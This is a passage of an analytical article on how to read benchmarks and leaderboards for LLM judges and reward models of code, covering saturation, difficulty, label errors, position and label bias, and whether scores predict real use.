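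| Judge's ability | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 52.4% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 56.0% |
| 3 | 97.6% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 86.6% |

On the old benchmark, judges with abilities of 0 and 1 score almost 12 points apart, but judges with abilities of 3 and 4 score only 1.5 points apart. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, it takes about 90 pairs for the first gap to exceed its 95% margin of error and about 570 for the second. JudgeBench has 42 coding pairs, which is too few for either gap.

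The new benchmark separates the two strong judges again, but the two weak ones now score close to guessing. CodeJudgeBench, which uses stronger generators, had a similar effect on the six judges of 2025, which averaged 95% on JudgeBench and 76% on the newer pairs. On this curve, that drop corresponds to an increase in difficulty of about 2.2 units. If the judges' ability also rose by 2.2 units, they would average 95% again on the same newer pairs. Judges that had seen the pairs in training would also score higher, and readers could not tell from the score alone which of the two had happened.

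Real items vary in difficulty, and *JEV-as-a-Judge* reports how this affects two judges, JEV and GPT-6. It groups 4,850 items by how many of 13 other LLM judges got each one wrong. The items come from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval, in the last of which the judge checks an answer against supplied evidence. Because the groups depend only on the other judges' errors, chance errors by JEV or GPT-6 can't have put items in the hard groups.

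| Other judges that got the item wrong | Items | JEV | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,286 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9% | 85.0% |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8% | 56.1% |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6% | 9.6% |

About two-thirds of the items were so easy that all 13 other judges got them right, and these items are almost no help in telling whether JEV or GPT-6 is better. Nearly all of the difference between the two comes from the 614 items (13% of the total) that between three and nine of the other judges got wrong. As judges improve, more items become easy enough for all of them to get right, which leaves fewer items that can separate one judge from another.

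The bottom row falls below 50%, which the simple curve never does. Shared mistakes or wrong labels can push scores that low. When the research team reviewed 26 HaluEval items on which both JEV and GPT-6 had been marked wrong, it agreed with the judges on 24. Mislabeled items don't get easier as judges improve, so scores on an old benchmark may level off before they reach 100%.

A single number is also too simple to describe a judge's ability. The newer Skywork reward model scores higher than GPT-6 on RewardBench (94.0% to 92.5%) but lower on JudgeBench (71.1% to 93.1%). If the two benchmarks measured the same ability, the better judge should score higher on both, apart from chance.

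### Are newer benchmarks always harder?

If a benchmark's age determined its scores, each judge would score highest on the oldest benchmark and lowest on the newest. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) can be used to test this because it ran the same judges on four benchmarks published over 15 months. Of these judges, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B is a reward model, and the two Qwen3 models are general-purpose LLMs.

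| Benchmark | First published | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | March 2024 | 97.6% | 86.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Bench | October 2024 | 92.3% | 72.6% | 67.6% |
| JudgeBench | October 2024 | 76.4% | 61.5% | 61.1% |
| RewardBench 2, split into pairs | June 2025 | 95.0% | 82.7% | 75.8% |

RewardBench 2 is the newest of the four benchmarks, yet all three judges get their second-highest scores on it. All three score lowest on JudgeBench, even though it came out in the same month as RM-Bench. The two Qwen3 models' scores rank the benchmarks in the same order as the Skywork scores, which would be weak evidence alone, given Land and Bikel's doubts about a model from the Skywork series.

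These figures cover all subjects, not just code. RewardBench 2 has no coding section, and code makes up only 12% of JudgeBench's main set. GPT-6's results on code alone don't follow age closely either. It scores 99.3% on RewardBench's code pairs, 97.6% on JudgeBench's and 89.1% on RM-Bench's, even though JudgeBench and RM-Bench are the same age.

In Nandakishore's results, most of the drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 comes from the four-response format. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B scores 87.6% in that format, ten points below its RewardBench score. It scores 95.0% when the same material is split into pairs, so the format accounts for about three-quarters of its drop. The figure is 70% for Qwen3-32B and 81% for Qwen3-8B. These scores leave out one section of RewardBench 2, in which several answers are equally good, so they can't be compared exactly with the 20-point average drop that Malik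 and colleagues report.

A wider set of results shows a similar pattern. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report seven benchmark scores for each of eight reward models, which come from other developers or from their own first series. The models average 93% on RewardBench, the oldest benchmark, and between 62% and 70% on the other six scores. Their average on RewardBench 2 is 70%, about the same as on RM-Bench and higher than the 65% on JudgeBench, even though guessing on RewardBench 2 yields only 25%.

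RewardBench is the easiest of these benchmarks, perhaps partly because it is older and developers have had more time to tune their models to it. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, performance on newer benchmarks did not consistently improve. For example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scores 93.1% on RewardBench, four points higher than Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, but 64.7% on RM-Bench, almost seven points lower.

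### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the causes of saturation in a more varied sample of 60 text benchmarks, which test abilities such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use. They took most of the benchmarks from developers' reports on new models and from widely cited papers. The benchmarks were between one month and nine and a half years old.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

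S = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅) / SE]²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE and close to 0 when the gap is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

Older benchmarks were only somewhat more likely to be saturated (55% of those more than five years old, compared with 43% of those less than two years old), and the difference could easily be due to chance. In a regression on many benchmark properties, age and the number of test items had the most consistent effects. The number of citations, used as a proxy for popularity, had no significant effect once age was taken into account.

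The link with size comes partly from how the index is defined. A larger test set has a smaller standard error, so the same gap between the top models produces a lower S. To reduce this effect, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items rather than the number itself, so CodeJudgeBench's 2,103 code-generation pairs count as only 46.

This choice changes whether the three judge benchmarks count as saturated, though their order stays much the same. For the five best of the six judges in the earlier comparison, which used 73 JudgeBench pairs, the index is about 0.78 on JudgeBench, 0.70 on RM-Bench and 0.61 on CodeJudgeBench. With the full number of pairs, it would be about 0.12 on JudgeBench and practically zero on the other two.

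The index also does not account for how close the scores are to the ceiling. The five judges scored between 76% and 82% on CodeJudgeBench, which leaves plenty of room for a better judge to score higher. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and they acknowledge that it is often difficult to distinguish from saturation in practice.

Benchmarks with hidden test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample contained only four hidden ones, too few to rule out a substantial benefit from secrecy. Expert-written benchmarks looked more durable than others of a similar age. Benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or leaked items, were more often saturated, but they were also about 20 months older on average, so the faults may not be the cause.

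A benchmark's age in months may be a poor measure of how much models have improved since its release. JudgeBench was less than four months old when o3-mini came out and got every coding pair right. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, only a month before JudgeBench appeared, and rapid progress in reasoning models then made the coding pairs easy.

### Can a saturated benchmark still separate models?

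Building a harder benchmark takes time, and two 2026 papers try to get more information from old ones. Both look at how models solved a task, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't show.

*SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by holding a knockout tournament between their answers. For each task, an LLM first sorts eight answers roughly by quality, so that the likely best ones don't meet in the first round. A judge then compares the answers in pairs, using fixed principles and a checklist that another LLM makes more detailed after each round. In a coding exercise that involved checking whether three numbers were integers, an early checklist covered only details that the tests didn't. A later one included whether the program rejected values such as 3.0.

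They tried this on four saturated benchmarks, including HumanEval for code, and compared the rankings with those from judging all 28 pairs of answers. The rank correlation was between 0.83 and 1.00, and both methods chose the same winner on all four. The tournament needed about 12 LLM calls per task instead of 28. On HumanEval it cost an estimated $59, compared with $174 for judging every pair.

For code, though, the simpler method of scoring each answer separately did equally well, with a correlation of 0.95 on HumanEval at a cost of only $17. The reference ranking also comes from an LLM judge, so the high correlations show that the tournament is a good, cheap substitute for more LLM judging, but not that either ranking is right. Using the tournament on a judge benchmark would be circular, because one would need a reliable judge to decide which judges are reliable.

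*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has a better check, because it compares its predictions with results on harder items. It divides benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity into items that the three strongest earlier models all solved and items that at least one of them failed. An LLM judge, shown only correct solutions, compares newer models' solutions to the first group with those of earlier models. The paper then uses these comparisons to predict how well the newer models will do on the second group.

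For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this reduced the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3, compared with assuming each new model was as good as the average earlier one. Scoring each solution separately worked much less well, as did using simple features such as length. In coding, hiding the models' reasoning more than tripled the error, while hiding their tool use made almost no difference.

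A similar test might work for judges that write out their reasoning. Two judges may both choose program A, one because it found the input on which B fails and the other because A looked tidier. Reward models and JEV return only numbers, so there would be no reasoning to compare. Many developers of closed models also withhold the full reasoning.

The method has also failed when a new kind of model appeared. In mathematics and science, it did no better than the simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. Reasoning models had just raised JudgeBench's coding scores from about 60% to the ceiling, so the method might have missed the largest improvement in judging on that benchmark to date.

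## How should a leaderboard of judges be read?

People usually consult a leaderboard of judges to choose one for a job, such as picking the best of five patches or rewarding a model during training. The score measures only how often the judge preferred the right program on one set of pairs, with one prompt and one scoring rule. There is much less evidence on whether a high-scoring judge will do the job well.

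### From pairs to picking the best program

CodeJudgeBench's best-of-five test is the closest to real use, because a judge has to prefer a correct program to every wrong one in a set of five. The table compares some of Jiang and colleagues' results on this test with those on ordinary pairs.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, all generators | Best-of-five, Claude-3.7-Sonnet's programs | Best-of-five, Gemini-2.5-Pro's programs |
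|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82% | 82% | 42% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 79% | 73% | 44% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 73% | 61% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 65% | 37% |
| RM-R1-32B | 66% | 51% | 39% |

Jiang and colleagues describe the best-of-five and pairwise rankings as consistent overall. The rank correlation across the 17 judges is 0.93 for Claude's programs but only 0.69 for Gemini-2.5-Pro's. RM-R1-32B, for example, ranks 15th on pairs but fourth on Gemini's best-of-five sets. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, since Gemini's sets cover only 256 problems.

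AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B score almost the same on pairs, but AceReason scores lower on both best-of-five tests. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its stronger preference for one position, which does more harm when a program has to win several comparisons in a row.

The best-of-five score differs from the share of problems on which the judge would finally choose a correct program. Suppose a judge picks a correct program over a wrong one 60% of the time, independently in each comparison. It goes through five programs in random order, comparing the winner so far with the next program.

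| Programs in the set | Random pick is correct | Judge's final pick is correct | Best-of-five score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, one wrong | 80% | 86% | 60% |
| One correct, four wrong | 20% | 29% | 13% |

The judge improves on a random pick in both cases, even though its best-of-five score is lower than the random pick's success rate. On the problems in Gemini-2.5-Pro's sets, a random pick would be correct about 63% of the time, but a best-of-five score of 42% doesn't mean that the judge chooses worse than chance. Measuring how much the judge helps would require the share of its final picks that pass the tests, which Jiang and colleagues don't report.

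### Do scores predict the results of training?

The more important use of reward models is in training, where the claims are stronger than the data. The abstract of the RM-Bench paper says that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with the performance of models trained using the reward models. Liu and colleagues tested this with four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and four chat models trained with them. They compared the reward models' RM-Bench scores with the chat models' results in mathematics, code and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), which the body of the paper calls moderate. For RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

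These p-values fit a sample of 12 points, presumably four models in three subjects, which would leave only four points for code. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to tell which benchmark predicts better.

The tests also share material. RM-Bench's coding prompts come from an extended version of HumanEval, and Liu and colleagues measured the chat models' coding partly on HumanEval+. Some of RM-Bench's safety prompts come from XSTest, which they also used to measure the chat models' safety. A reward model that suits those exercises could raise both scores without helping much with other code.

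RewardBench 2 avoids most of this overlap because Malik and colleagues collected new prompts and checked them against 20 common evaluations. They report that its scores correlate strongly with performance in best-of-N sampling, where a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. For training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts a chat model towards higher rewards, they call the scores a helpful signal but warn that choosing the highest scorer won't ensure a good chat model. Results can get significantly worse if the reward model and the chat model come from different model families.

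RewardBench 2 predicts best-of-N results better than it predicts training results, which makes sense because picking one of several finished responses is almost the same task as the benchmark. Training keeps changing the chat model's responses to increase the reward, so they may expose weaknesses in the judge that the benchmark's fixed responses did not. RewardBench 2 has no code section, so its results are only indirect evidence about judges of code.

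### Scoring one program at a time

Many applications need a score for a single program, but most leaderboards test whether judges can pick the better of two. On CodeJudgeBench, judges asked to score each program from 1 to 5 gave both programs in a pair the same score in roughly half of the cases. Scoring programs individually also revealed differences between judges that looked equally good at comparing pairs.

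| Judge | Accuracy on pairs | Correct program scored higher | Wrong program scored higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 46% | 8% | 47% |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 72% | 33% | 31% | 37% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 39% | 10% | 52% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 67% | 21% | 31% | 47% |

Qwen3-8B and the distilled model based on it are within half a point of each other on pairs. When they score programs separately and don't give a tie, Qwen3-8B gives the correct program the higher score 80% of the time and the distilled model does so 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gets 67% on pairs, but when it scores programs separately, it gives the wrong program the higher score more often than the correct one. Its result on pairs is therefore a poor reason to choose it for single scores.

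### What a label can do to a ranking

Swapping the order of two programs can change a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points on CodeJudgeBench, and a short note about one of them can have a much larger effect. In an April 2026 audit, Zhao and colleagues left the programs unchanged but added notes to the prompt about the one shown first. One note called it a refined revision, another attributed it to a well-known model, and another described its tone as confident and constructive.

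The table shows two small open models on code generation, with and without the note about a confident tone.

| Judge and prompt | Correct program first | Correct program second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no note | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, with note | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no note | 61.0% | 44.3% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, with note | 92.6% | 8.4% | 50.5% |

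If a tester used the note and always put the correct program first, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would beat Qwen3-4B by 16 points. When both orders are averaged, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B does no better than guessing. The same holds for the audit's other notes, none of which changes either judge's average score across the two orders by more than three points on code generation. These scores leave out unusable answers, so Qwen3-4B's scores cover fewer than half of its inputs.

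Averaging preserves the ranking but hides how unreliable the individual verdicts have become. With the note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B can be right in both orders on at most 8.4% of the pairs, so its score would fall to 8.4% or less under the both-orders rule.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but only with the correct program first. The note about a refined revision raised its code-generation score from 80.0% to 89.2%, and a note that the first program came with a longer response lowered it to 70.0%. Without results for the reverse order, we can't tell whether the model judged better or worse. In test writing, the score with the distracting note is 61.0% in the detailed results but 62.5% in the paper's introduction.

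Labels like these can easily get into real prompts. A coding agent that revises its own patch may pass both versions to a judge as "original" and "revised", and the judge may favour the "revised" version whatever the code does.

### Repeated runs and longer reasoning

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues ran each judge twice on the same items. The GPT model repeated its verdict on 85% of code-generation pairs, 93% of repair pairs and 70% of test-writing pairs. A leaderboard average can stay stable despite these changes because those in opposite directions cancel out, but that doesn't help someone who relies on a single verdict about one patch.

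However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its code-generation verdict 59% of the time with the neutral prompt and 86% when one program carried a note about a confident tone. It became more consistent because it nearly always chose the program with the note.

A judge's score also depends on how much it reasons before answering. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained a reward model that can either name the better response at once or reason first. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.3% on RM-Bench when it answered at once and 88.2% when it reasoned. An immediate answer took about 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one 27 seconds. The lower score may be the relevant one for a team that has to judge a million candidates, because reasoning about each could take too long.

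On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 26% of the verdicts but changed 18% from right to wrong. A leaderboard entry that gives only a model's name leaves out the reasoning setting, which can matter as much as the choice of model.

### How DevBench chose its judge

*DevBench* chose Gemini 2.5 Flash to score code completions for relevance and helpfulness, partly because the model belongs to a different family from the nine models under test and partly because it scored 74.66 on CodeJudgeBench.

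That score is the average of three results: 77.15 for code generation, 77.00 for repair and 69.82 for test writing. It puts Gemini 2.5 Flash fifth of the 26 judges. All three results come from comparing pairs for correctness. *DevBench* instead has the judge score each completion alone, on two scales from 0 to 5, for qualities other than correctness. Single scores have the advantage that they can't depend on the order of two programs, but Jiang and colleagues published results for them on only ten open models, which don't include Gemini 2.5 Flash. The leaderboard therefore showed that the model was a fairly capable judge of contest code, but gave little evidence of how well it would do the scoring in *DevBench*.

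The comparison with human scores is much better evidence. The team first adjusted the judge's prompt using data on whether developers had accepted, edited or rejected 10,000 completions. It then compared the judge with annotators on 450 separate completions. The rank correlation was 0.81 overall and ranged by language from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python.

This check also showed what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, which a leaderboard average cannot show. The judge's score differed from the annotators' by more than two points on 50 completions, and it was too high on 31 of them. Nineteen of the 31 contained subtle errors, such as an off-by-one boundary or a reference to the wrong variable. The other 12 included unrequested code. Where the judge's score was too low, it had mostly marked down documentation that was short but accurate.

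The judge's scores still shouldn't replace tests. Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest judge scores, 9.22 and 9.13 out of 10, but passed the tests on only 32.1% and 35.8% of tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, 43.5%, but a judge score of 6.11. *DevBench* attributes the difference to the criteria, because a completion can fit its context and still fail a hidden test.

One result is hard to explain that way. In C#, Mistral Medium 3.5 passed no tests, and its completions had a similarity of 0.00 to the reference solutions, yet the judge gave them 9.26. Almost any real attempt would share some text with the reference, so a fault in the evaluation seems more likely, for example if the judge and the tests received different outputs. The human check could easily miss this because its 450 items, if split evenly, would include only about eight C# completions from each model.

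### Old scores in new papers

A published score can be out of date by the time someone quotes it. Wu and colleagues write that even GPT-4o or top reward models reach only about 64% on JudgeBench. In the original JudgeBench paper, 64% was the best score for a reward model, but o1-preview reached about 75% and o3-mini 80.9%. Wu and colleagues' own results list an existing reward model at 73.4% and theirs at 73.0%, which would look like a breakthrough to a reader who took 64% as the current limit. The general-purpose judges in their comparison are GPT-4o, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro, all from 2024.

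Scores for the same model can also differ between papers. Wu and colleagues list the reward model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B at 71.3% on RM-Bench, while Liu and colleagues, who built the benchmark, list it at 69.0%. A new model at 70% would look better or worse than this one depending on which figure its developers copied. It is safer to compare scores from a single test run, or to run the older model again.

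### Before choosing a judge

The most useful test is a small one on the reader's own task. It should use programs from the generator whose output the judge will assess, the prompt and reasoning setting planned for real use, and outcomes that someone has checked. If the judge will compare pairs, the test should present each pair in both orders. Items used to improve the prompt should stay out of the final test, as in *DevBench*.

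Even 100 pairs can be enough to rule out a poor judge, but they won't separate two similar ones. Suppose two judges see the same 100 pairs, and on 20 of them exactly one judge is right. One judge would have to be right on at least 15 of those 20 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If the split is 12 to 8, cost or speed is a better basis for choosing between them.

For a published score, it helps to look up the following:

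- the benchmark's version, and which of its tasks the average includes
- the date of the score, the exact model and its reasoning setting
- which models wrote the programs, and whether they resemble the ones to be judged
- the shares of easy, medium and hard pairs, and who decided which were hard
- the scoring rule, including how it treats ties, contradictory verdicts and unusable answers
- the number of pairs, and how many different problems they come from
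- where the labels come from, and whether anyone has audited them
- the judge's result on a small, checked sample from the task at hand
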